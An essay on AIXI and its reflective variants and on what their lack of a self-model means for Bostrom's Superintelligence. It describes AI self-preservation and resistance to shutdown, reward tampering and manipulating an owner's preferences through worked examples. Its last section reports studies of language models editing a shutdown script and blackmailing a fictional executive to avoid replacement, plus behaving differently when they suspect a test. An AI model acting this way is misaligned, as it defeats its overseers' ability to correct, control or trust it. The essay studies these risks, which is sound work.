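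$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi)\, Q(\nu, \pi, a)$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the current probability of environment $\nu$, and $\omega(\pi)$ is the current probability that the agent is following policy $\pi$. $Q(\nu, \pi, a)$ is the reward the agent would expect in $\nu$ if it took action $a$ now and followed $\pi$ afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The only "max" is over the current action, and the agent predicts all its later actions.

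The two-lever game shows the difference. Two pulls remain. The left lever always pays 4, and the right lever either always pays 10, with probability 1/3, or always pays nothing. Suppose Self-AIXI expects to choose the better lever on its last pull with probability *c*. The expected total from the two pulls is then (14 + 14*c*)/3 if it pulls the right lever first and (22 + 2*c*)/3 if it pulls the left lever first.

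| Expected chance of choosing well (*c*) | Pull left now | Pull right now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.67 | 7 | Left |
| 2/3 | 7.78 | 7.78 | Either |
| 1 | 8 | 9.33 | Right |

Self-AIXI makes the same choice as AIXI when *c* is 1, but when *c* is below 2/3, it assigns too low a probability to using what it would learn from the right lever.

Self-AIXI's confidence can grow because it keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value. It updates its hypotheses about its own policy on those choices, and so comes to predict more of them. Its value estimates are then based on better future behaviour, which improves its next choice. Catt and colleagues studied whether this learning could replace AIXI's exhaustive planning. They also tested computable approximations of the two agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

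Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The first of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. This has the same circularity as the grain of truth problem, because adding the policy to those considered changes the agent's predictions and so may change its policy. Catt and colleagues left the problem for later work. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* did so independently.

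The second assumption is that an unusual action doesn't make the agent's later performance much worse. Catt and colleagues measure performance by how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. If each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, the expected shortfall after the most damaging action must be less than about 1.11 times the shortfall on the agent's normal path. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

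Self-AIXI drops AIXI's assumption that the agent will make every later choice by the same maximising rule. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Percepts change only the probabilities it assigns to environments, and actions change only the probabilities it assigns to policies, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies Self-AIXI as an agent still separate from its environment.

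### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to include AIXI's actions in its hypotheses is to have one program produce the whole history of actions and percepts. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seemed to have studied it in detail.

Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's original method for predicting a sequence of symbols. The sequence is the first action, the first percept, the second action, and so on. The programs receive no actions as input and have to account for them, much as Box 1's worlds do. When joint AIXI considers an action $a$ after a history $h$, it gives the next percept $e$ the probability

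$$P(e \mid h, a) = \frac{\sum_q w_q\, q(h, a, e)}{\sum_q w_q\, q(h, a)}$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $q$, and $q(h, a)$ is the probability that $q$ gives to the history followed by the action. Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, taking the best action at every future step.

In this formula, an action changes the weights of the hypotheses, so joint AIXI treats its own choice as evidence, as Box 1's agent does. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent will open a door with probability 0.9 and there is a reward behind it. Under the second, the agent will open it with probability 0.1 and the room is empty. When joint AIXI considers opening the door, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 and that of the second falls to 0.1, because the first made the action more likely. Joint AIXI therefore expects a reward with probability 0.9, whereas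 an agent that learned only from percepts would expect one with probability 0.5.

If every hypothesis combined an independently chosen agent and environment, this effect would disappear, and the agent would make essentially the same predictions as AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that lets hypotheses predict actions but updates their weights only by how well they predict percepts. They suggest it combines features of evidential and causal decision theory.

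#### The copying environment

Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that none of its programs can carry out, so the usual theorems about Solomonoff prediction don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions and joint AIXI only has to predict the percepts.

Their negative result uses an extremely simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would probably understand this after a few tries. AIXI would learn it too, because its hypothesis class contains a short program that copies the action. That program never makes a mistake, and if it is 10 bits long, it has a weight of about 1/1000. AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of percepts therefore never falls below about 1/1000, however long the sequence gets.

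Some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from fully learning this rule. However many examples it has seen, the probability it assigns to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts, given the actions, goes to zero. The sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, because otherwise a single program could produce all the actions and percepts, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that the agent learned to predict them.

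The positive result comes from normalising the predictor, which means scaling up its probabilities until they sum to 1. For example, joint AIXI might give the correct percept a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.199 unassigned. After normalisation, the correct percept has a probability of about 0.999.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment with computable rules, as long as the interaction goes on forever. The probability it assigns to the correct percept approaches 1 even if an adversary chooses all the actions.

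Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI keeps leaving some probability unassigned in the copying environment. It doesn't keep expecting the wrong number, since normalisation corrects its predictions. If missing probability is interpreted as death, the agent would repeatedly suspect, for no good reason, that it was about to die. Normalisation removes this error but also prevents the agent from representing death in this way.

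#### When joint AIXI chooses for itself

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. The harmful sequence exists, but the agent might never produce it. Its programs cannot compute its choices, but this does not mean that the choices are arranged to deceive it.

The positive theorem is limited too, because it covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always pulled the left lever would learn to predict the result perfectly while remaining wrong about the right lever. The theorem also gives no useful bound on how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

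They conclude that these difficulties support Hutter's original decision to use separate hypotheses for environments when studying an agent outside its world. Reflective AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses can include the process that chooses its actions.

### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), co-written by Hutter, combines joint prediction with hypotheses that can include the agent. It mainly studies what happens when several learning agents meet. Two AIXI agents cannot include each other in their hypothesis classes. The paper argues that removing this limit would not be enough if an agent still treated the other's choice as unrelated to its own.

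The paper's standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, the case that Yudkowsky's readers used against AIXI. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own will defect.

Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability *s* to the other agent being a copy that makes the same choice, and otherwise expects it to choose by tossing a coin. The expected payoff is then 1 + *s* for cooperating and 2 − *s* for defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/2.

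Each of the paper's hypotheses, called "universes", describes the agent's policy and its environment together. The agent updates the probabilities of these universes using its own actions as well as its percepts, so an action can be evidence about other agents. The paper takes this evidential approach partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict actions and percepts together.

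A preference for short programs makes such similarities likely from the start. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the rest of the world consists mainly of a second agent. If the second agent is a copy, a program could describe it with perhaps 20 more bits, as an instruction to run the same policy again, whereas a completely different agent might need another 1,000. The universe with the copy then takes 1,020 bits instead of 2,000, so it has a far higher prior weight.

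For a universe in the hypothesis class, the agent's total prediction error, in bits, is at most the length of the universe's description. If the agent treated itself and the rest of the world as unrelated, its bound for the universe with the copy would be about 2,000 bits instead of 1,020. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* warns that the actual errors may be much smaller than either bound, and that the two agents can even make identical predictions. But the agent that allows for similarities between itself and the world never predicts worse on average over all universes, weighted by their priors.

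#### A predictor that its hypotheses can use

The paper gives two ways to include the agent in its own hypothesis class. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new device called a reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers questions only about the predictor the agent uses, not about arbitrary programs. The predictor averages over all the universes in the class, and the programs that generate those universes may consult the oracle. A universe can thus contain agents that use the same predictor as the agent trying to understand it.

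This definition is circular, so it was not obvious that such a predictor could exist. The paper proves that one does, though there may be more than one. It also proves that the predictor converges to correct predictions in every universe in the class.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays missing |
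| Prior weights | Agents can have different ones | All agents must share the same ones |
| Planning | Over an unlimited future | A limited number of steps, then predicted behaviour |

The inductor still allows missing probability to be interpreted as death, but its agents can't plan ahead without limit. The paper leaves combining the advantages of the two devices to later work.

In repeated games where the players see each other's moves, the paper proves that its agents approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how the others' choices are related to its own. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects against a copy of itself gets no evidence about what the copy would do if the agent cooperated. The theorem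 therefore allows copies to cooperate but doesn't guarantee it. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities needs further conditions.

The agent must also give every possible action a nonzero probability, which avoids the division by zero that Box 1's agent faces when it is certain what it will do. One way to do this is to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

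### The anvil, the rewrite and the furnace

These versions differ most in how they treat their own future choices. Reflective AIXI and joint AIXI plan every later step themselves, so they assume that an intact planner will make those choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two forms of its agent, a full planner and a limited planner. The full planner makes the same assumption, because it ignores its hypotheses' predictions of its own actions when it plans. The limited planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on those predictions for later steps.

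| Version | Its own destruction | Changes to its program | Damage to its hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Can consider worlds in which an exact copy breaks | Plans as if there were none | Plans as if its reasoning stayed intact |
| Self-AIXI | Much as in AIXI | Can predict different behaviour afterwards | Can learn from its own past faults |
| Joint AIXI | Can include its actions in the same physical laws as the anvil | Plans as if there were none | Plans as if its reasoning stayed intact |
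| Universe-based agent, full planning | Can learn from similar agents | Plans as if there were none | Plans as if its reasoning stayed intact |
| Universe-based agent, limited planning | Can learn from similar agents | Can predict different behaviour afterwards | Can learn from its own faults and those of similar agents |

In the furnace example, the yard is worth 7, while the furnace is worth 10 if heat is harmless and about 6.5 if heat can scramble the robot's program. If the robot assigns probability *d* to this danger, the furnace's expected value is 10 − 3.5*d*, so the robot chooses the yard only if *d* is above about 86%.

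Suppose the robot has seen the furnace scramble several robots of the same make. A universe-based agent can consider programs that apply the same rule to those robots and to itself. A program that makes an exception for the agent needs extra bits. If it needs three more bits and the two programs fit the evidence equally well, *d* is 8/9, or about 89%, which is just enough. The extra bits here make it less probable that the agent is spared, whereas in Bensinger's anvil problem they made its destruction less probable.

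Only the limited planner can make full use of this. It can predict that a scrambled robot will act at random and earn nothing. The full planner would still value the furnace at 10, because its plans assume it will always pick the best actions, whatever the heat has done. Self-AIXI can also predict that it will act at random after high temperature readings, but only from its own past behaviour. It can't learn this from other robots' accidents, because percepts don't change its beliefs about its policy.

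A limited planner could compare rewrites of its program in the same way, by predicting what the machine would do after each one. It would still need actions that write to its own memory. AIXItl lost the Precommitment game because it had no such actions, and a better set of hypotheses would not have given it any.

Improvements are harder for an agent to foresee than damage. Small faults can show it what losing part of its computing power does, but it can't easily work out what a cleverer version of itself would choose. All the agents in the table also have unlimited computing power, so a faster processor wouldn't help them. They couldn't win the HeatingUp game by thinking less either, because their calculations aren't among the actions they can choose. Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agent is the only model derived from AIXI in which the world carries out the agent's calculations.

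## Does the limitation weaken the arguments of Superintelligence?

Bostrom's main argument is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to survive, keep its goals and gain resources. It might become powerful very quickly by improving itself, and people would find it hard to give it the right goal in time. This argument does not start from the ideal agent in Box 1, and none of its claims is a theorem about AIXI. But some of them assume a machine that knows people can switch it off or rewrite it, so AIXI's limitation could weaken one claim without affecting another.

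### Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal?

Bostrom calls his first claim the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like two axes at right angles on a graph. He had published the thesis two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

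An agent can count sand very well without any idea of what the agent itself is, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't seem to need a self-model. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended only the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He used AIXI as a theoretical example, arguing that a designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal and that AIXI is in theory the best agent at maximising such a signal. AIXI works the same way whatever earns the reward, so the thesis seemed true in this extreme case.

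The 2012 draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* called AIXI the best agent for maximising a utility function. Armstrong changed this to reward signals after the reader's correction on LessWrong, but the change doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the designer wants paperclips, and each day a counter sends the robot a reward equal to the number it displays. The robot has ten days, and can either make ten paperclips a day or spend the first day rewiring the counter to display 50.

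| Plan | Paperclips | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips every day | 100 | 100 |
| Rewire the counter, then rest | 0 | 9 × 50 = 450 |

AIXI would choose the second plan if it understood the wiring, but an agent that wanted paperclips would choose the first. The designer can change what triggers the reward, but AIXI's final goal is always the reward itself. Armstrong acknowledged in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, and set them aside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) states that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually takes over its own reward.

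The published paper also has an example that doesn't depend on rewards. Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. He then supposes that an AIXI-like super-agent with unlimited resources had to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goals. If the super-agent could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

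Dualism does no harm in this thought experiment. The designer really is outside the world, so it doesn't matter whether the designer understands its own destruction, and the machine it designs is an ordinary computable object that it can model. But the designer's goals have to be about the world. An AIXI that maximized only its reward would design a machine to protect that reward, so an agent with a utility function over worlds, like the one in Box 1, would be a better designer.

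Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, accepts the objection that AIXItl can only care about direct functions of its sensory data and couldn't easily be made to want, say, huge diamonds. It denies that this matters, because the thesis says only that for every goal, some possible agent has it, and one unsuitable design can't refute that. Armstrong's case doesn't rest on AIXI alone. He points out that anyone who denies the thesis must claim that there is some goal for which no efficient machine could exist, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years trying to build one.

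A self-model matters if reflection can change an agent's goals. The simplest formulas for agents with arbitrary goals give them no way to modify themselves. Arbital concedes that these formulas alone would not rule out that all agents able to reflect on themselves end up with the same goal and outperform the rest. It replies that researchers had also described agents that reflect on themselves and keep whatever utility function their designers chose. In early 2017, these agents still needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered, and a function such as 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion steps when n is only 5.

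One reader of Armstrong's draft suggested another way for reflection to matter. A machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that ability might also lead it to decide that one particular goal is right. Armstrong called this an extraordinary claim and asked why philosophical ability should produce a goal when mathematical ability does not. The reader answered that it wasn't unlikely enough to dismiss. Neither could settle the matter, and studying AIXI can't settle it either, since AIXI never reconsiders its goal.

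The limitation therefore removes one example of the orthogonality thesis but does not refute the thesis, at least in its weaker form. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong's paper for being unclear about whether it claims only theoretical possibility or something stronger. AIXI could never have supported a stronger claim about which goals real machines are likely to have.

### Would it have reasons to stay switched on?

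The next claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to stop others from changing its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones.

Both arguments assume that the agent can see the connection. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 0.5 per step, but its owner will switch it off for good after the first. It could instead use the first step to disable the switch, earning nothing for that step.

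| Choice | Total if the planner ignores the shutdown | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 0.5 |
| Disable the switch | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the planner gives probability *w* to the hypothesis that its rewards stop when the owner uses the switch, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 + 4.5(1 − *w*). The planner disables the switch once *w* is above 1/9. The threshold is the same in the anvil example, so an AIXI that failed to avoid the anvil might also let its owner switch it off. Nobody has settled how large *w* would be for AIXI, so nobody knows whether it would resist shutdown.

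This exposes a gap in Bostrom's reasoning. He writes that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such instrumental reasons. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg's measure of intelligence, yet it may fail to recognise the most basic one, the reason to avoid being shut down. Intelligence in Legg's sense is therefore not enough for the thesis, which also requires that the agent can represent its own shutdown.

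The book may hint at this condition. The 2012 paper says that many intelligent agents would pursue these instrumental values. The book's version, as quoted in Goertzel (2015), *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". A situated agent senses and acts on its surroundings. AIXI does that too, so the added word excludes it only if "situated" also means that the agent is physically part of those surroundings.

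AIXI does even worse at protecting its goals. Bostrom considers this more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. AIXI plans as if its old goal would still guide its choices after somebody had changed that goal, as the stamp-collecting robot did when it pressed the button by mistake.

Bostrom also lists situations where an agent has good reason to change its goals. For example, it might make keeping promises a final goal so that others who can inspect it will trust it in a deal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might want to change its utility function to cooperate and bargain better. An agent also needs a self-model to understand this exception, because it has to know that others can read its program, as Omega does in the Precommitment game.

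AIXI can still develop a drive for resources, because factories, money and computers are all part of its environment, and it can learn that controlling them leads to more reward. It can learn the same about the button that delivers the reward and the people who guard it. So the part of the thesis that most directly threatens people holds for AIXI too, even if AIXI would carelessly destroy itself.

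### Can it start an intelligence explosion?

In chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom describes the speed of an intelligence explosion as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. People supply most of the effort at first, and the system may later supply more. The ratio does not refer to an ideal agent.

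AIXI fits this picture badly. It has no use for a better program, and a limited machine that copied its planning formula would undervalue one. Suppose the best action at each step is worth 1, but the machine's weak search earns only 0.5 on average. The machine has ten steps left and can use one of them to install a better search that earns 0.9.

| Choice | Value the machine expects | Actual average |
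|---|---|---|
| Keep the present search | 10 | 5 |
| Install the better search | 9 | 8.1 |

The machine keeps its weak search because it assumes its future choices will be perfect anyway. It counts the step it would lose by improving the search, but not the benefit. A machine that reasoned this way would never start to improve itself.

An AIXI-like machine could still build other machines. As Arbital notes, agents that can't modify themselves may create subagents, which are ordinary parts of their environment. A machine rewarded for designing better AI programs could work on them as it would on bridges or drugs, and one of those programs could design the next. An intelligence explosion needs a system that is good at AI research, but that system doesn't have to recognise itself as one of the things it studies.

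A self-model matters more for the outcome of the intelligence explosion. A machine that has no concept of being replaced has no particular reason to pass its goals on to the programs it designs. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to preserve its goals through many rounds of improvement, but AIXI does not support that expectation.

### Does the problem of loading values depend on AIXI?

AIXI's failings mostly support Bostrom's argument about value loading. He claims that people don't know how to give a powerful machine a goal about the world, and AIXI, the most famous formal model of intelligence, can't even be given one.

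In Bostrom's chapter 12, the reward-channel problem applies fully to the reinforcement learner and partly to the observation-utility maximiser. The value learner, AI-VL, avoids the problem in theory but may try to influence whatever determines its values.

Armstrong (2015) studied this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection*. For example, a robot's goal might be to build whatever its owner asks for at the end of ten days. It can finish five clinics or ten libraries in that time, and the owner is leaning towards clinics. If the robot can persuade the owner to want libraries by spending one day on it, it finishes nine requested buildings instead of five. A robot that wanted to satisfy the owner's original preference would gain nothing from persuading the owner.

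Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, as AI-VL does. He adds that this requirement may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew of general agents with the necessary features. He also adapted one of his earlier ideas to agents that change their utility functions in more general ways.

None of this depends on the boundary between agent and world. A robot that understood its own circuits perfectly would have the same reason to persuade its owner, so removing the dualism from AIXI would still leave most of the value-loading problem unsolved.

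According to Arbital, Christiano takes seriously a more practical version of the worry, though it isn't his main hypothesis. Training might be able to check only goals that are direct functions of what a system senses, so only those goals might remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. If that were true, the orthogonality thesis would fail, because real machines could have AIXI's sort of goal but not the goals people want them to have. In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano warned that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

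### Is Box 1 a good standard?

Bostrom says that his ideal agent is useful as a "standard by which to judge heuristic approximations". The limitation could do the most harm here. Practical methods differ largely in what they leave out to save time, memory and energy. Box 1's agent uses none of these to calculate, so we can't use it to judge whether any of those savings was worthwhile.

Suppose two robots are in a burning room. One spends five minutes comparing every route and selects the exit that was best when it started, but the fire has since blocked that exit. The other runs through the first door it sees. If the robots are judged only by the quality of the action they select, given the information at the start, the first is closer to the ideal, even though the second clearly did better. The second would score higher under Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded definition, which covers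 everything that happens while a program runs.

If AIXI is the standard, a closer approximation can be a worse machine. A crude robot built to avoid heat stays away from the furnace, while a robot that faithfully copies AIXI's planning takes the job there, and the heat destroys its computer. Box 1's agent would choose the yard, so it is a better standard than AIXI, but it still doesn't account for the computing resources its own reasoning uses.

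An analogy with chess offers a reasonable defence of Box 1. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Players can use the resulting tables to reliably check whether a move was a mistake, but not to decide how long to think. Box 1 can be useful in the same limited way when thinking takes few resources and the machine's own hardware isn't at risk. But Bostrom is writing about machines that rebuild themselves, and neither condition is likely to hold for them.

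On the other hand, Box 1 is part of a short history of AI. Very little in the book depends on it, and none of the arguments' premises do. The argument for orthogonality uses an informal idea of intelligence, the argument about the intelligence explosion uses rates of improvement, and chapter 12 defines its own formal agents.

The exception is Bostrom's remark that people can sometimes work out what an optimal agent would do. A reader might infer that real machines will behave more like that agent as they become more intelligent. That inference would be risky with AIXI, which may be wrong about its own shutdown, but it is safer with the agent in Box 1, which can foresee a world in which it no longer exists. On balance, the box seems to be an illustration, and the missing self-model does little damage to the book through it.

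### Priors that evidence cannot correct

The standard has another weakness, unrelated to dualism. AIXI's starting probabilities depend on the universal machine that runs its programs. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly.

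Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior, a universal prior that can be constructed for any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, as soon as it does anything else. The prior gives this environment a very high weight compared with the usual mixture. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights.

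The strength of the dogma depends on a number ε. After any history in which the agent has obeyed, the environment with the hell has probability 1/(1 + ε) and the usual mixture has ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, these are 10/11 and 1/11. On a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying can then be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent that expects 0.2 from the left lever will therefore never try the right one, even if the right one would give the maximum reward forever.

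Such an AIXI can do worse than random guessing. In a task where it earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogma that makes it predict only every third bit correctly would give it an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime. It scrambles the effects of actions so that no action changes the reward the agent expects, which makes every policy equally good by AIXI's own rule.

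Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal also fails to distinguish AIXI from other policies, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival forever once their actions first differ, so the rival does worse in that environment. Legg's measure of intelligence doesn't establish that AIXI is optimal either, because it too depends on the choice of universal machine. With the wrong machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum and doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

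Allowing only "natural" machines is difficult, because an obvious test of naturalness would let some dogmatic machines through. The test is whether a machine and an ordinary reference machine can each imitate the other with a short additional program. The dogmatic machine with ε at 0.1 needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, most of the extra length describes the dogma, and a dogma such as "always pull the left lever" is short. Somebody also has to choose the reference machine for the test. Leike and Hutter call an earlier mathematical attempt to find a natural machine remarkable but unsuccessful.

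More exploration would help, but it brings back the danger of the anvil. The agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's planning, eventually does well on average whichever universal machine is used. To do so, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters much, since it would then be doing as well as any agent could there.

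These results weaken Box 1 more than dualism does. Leike and Hutter's theorems concern AIXI, but they say the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners generally. Box 1's agent also starts with a prior its designers choose, and a prior that heavily favoured worlds where any change of routine ends in disaster would paralyse it in much the same way. Bostrom hoped that enough evidence would remove moderate differences between priors. The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, but its bias persists because the agent never runs the experiment that would correct it.

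An approximation could therefore match AIXI perfectly and still be stupid if AIXI had a bad prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but allow that it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI. AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it actually takes.

This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis either, but Armstrong's argument for it needs another correction. He called AIXI better than any other agent "up to a finite constant", but no such guarantee holds across universal machines. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* goes further, treating the universal machine as a form of embodiment and arguing that, because this body determines everything AIXI does, intelligence and goals can't be independent. The premise shows that a program's performance depends on what runs it. Refuting Armstrong's claim would also require finding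 a goal that no combination of program and body could pursue intelligently.

### Does the book mistake one kind of AI for all of them?

Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AIXI in 2003 and organised a conference on the impacts of AI with Bostrom in 2012, rejects the whole idea of AI as a maximiser. He accepts that the arguments in *Superintelligence* have some logical foundation, but thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of reward-maximising systems for dangers of AI in general.

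Goertzel's alternative is "open-ended intelligence", a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas in which many interacting parts gradually learn to coordinate. Such a system revises or abandons its goals as it develops, much as a growing child becomes interested in new things. It may also change the boundary between itself and its surroundings. He says his own project, OpenCog, starts with formal goals that guide the system without fully controlling it.

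The charge about rewards is partly unfair to the book. Bostrom warns against reward maximisation in chapter 12 and spends most of the chapter on other ways of loading values, and the agent in Box 1 assigns value to whole worlds. But Goertzel objects to a fixed utility function for the same reasons, so replacing the reward with a utility function doesn't answer his objection.

Goertzel also thinks that the orthogonality thesis shows only what is possible. He points out that thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that. Engineers will build an AI, teach it and live with it rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and he finds it very unlikely that a superintelligence with such a history would devote itself to paperclips. This is a fair complaint about any argument that moves from "possible" to "probable",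 but Goertzel gives no estimate of his own and admits that nobody can put a number on these risks.

Goertzel's objection to instrumental convergence is more specific. An AI that can create any successor it can imagine has more designs to choose from than a rival that insists on successors that continue its own identity and goals, so it will probably win a competition between them. Bostrom could accept that an AI with excellent reason to preserve its goals might lose to one that doesn't preserve its own, because he is describing what an agent with a goal has reason to do, while Goertzel is describing which agents would come to dominate.

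If Goertzel is right, AIXI's lack of a self-model is a minor matter, because Bostrom has already gone wrong by assuming that advanced AI will pursue a fixed goal. The systems companies have built since the book came out test that assumption better than either man's intuitions do.

### What trained language models do about their own shutdown

Companies train large language models to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody builds them by approximating AIXI's formula. Their training data includes a great deal about people switching off computers, and they act by producing text, the same medium they learn to predict.

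In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested such models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Each model solved a series of easy mathematics problems on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by changing the script that performed the shutdown. Several leading models sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, a model interfered in up to 97% of runs.

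The prompt's wording made a large difference. Models resisted more when it suggested that their own survival was at stake, and less when it told them more forcefully to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown had confused the models. When they added that accepting the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. The Palisade team replied that clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not always end it. In 2026 they reported that a language model controlling a robot dog had also sometimes interfered with its shutdown.

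Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what 16 models would do about being replaced. Each model handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

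Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and that it left the models few other options. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized this kind of research more broadly, comparing it to early studies of ape language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control experiments. A model that resists shutdown might be reasoning about its task, following the stronger of two instructions, or continuing a story the way stories about threatened computers usually go.

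Whichever explanation is right, these models can use information about their own shutdown when they choose what to do, and they didn't need a solution to AIXI's problem first. The objection that an intelligent agent might not notice the threat is now much weaker for such systems. However, their sensitivity to wording is hard to reconcile with a single fixed goal, which gives Goertzel some support.

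The experiments don't show that the models understand themselves as physical machines. In the Palisade test, the shutdown script was a file in the model's environment, and AIXI could learn about such a file too. If its *w* was above 1/9 in the example with the switch, it would also disable the script, while still planning as if nothing could happen to the process that made its choices. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, an experimenter would have to threaten the model's reasoning without affecting its tasks or rewards, for example by offering it a change that would make its later decisions worse in a way it had never seen.
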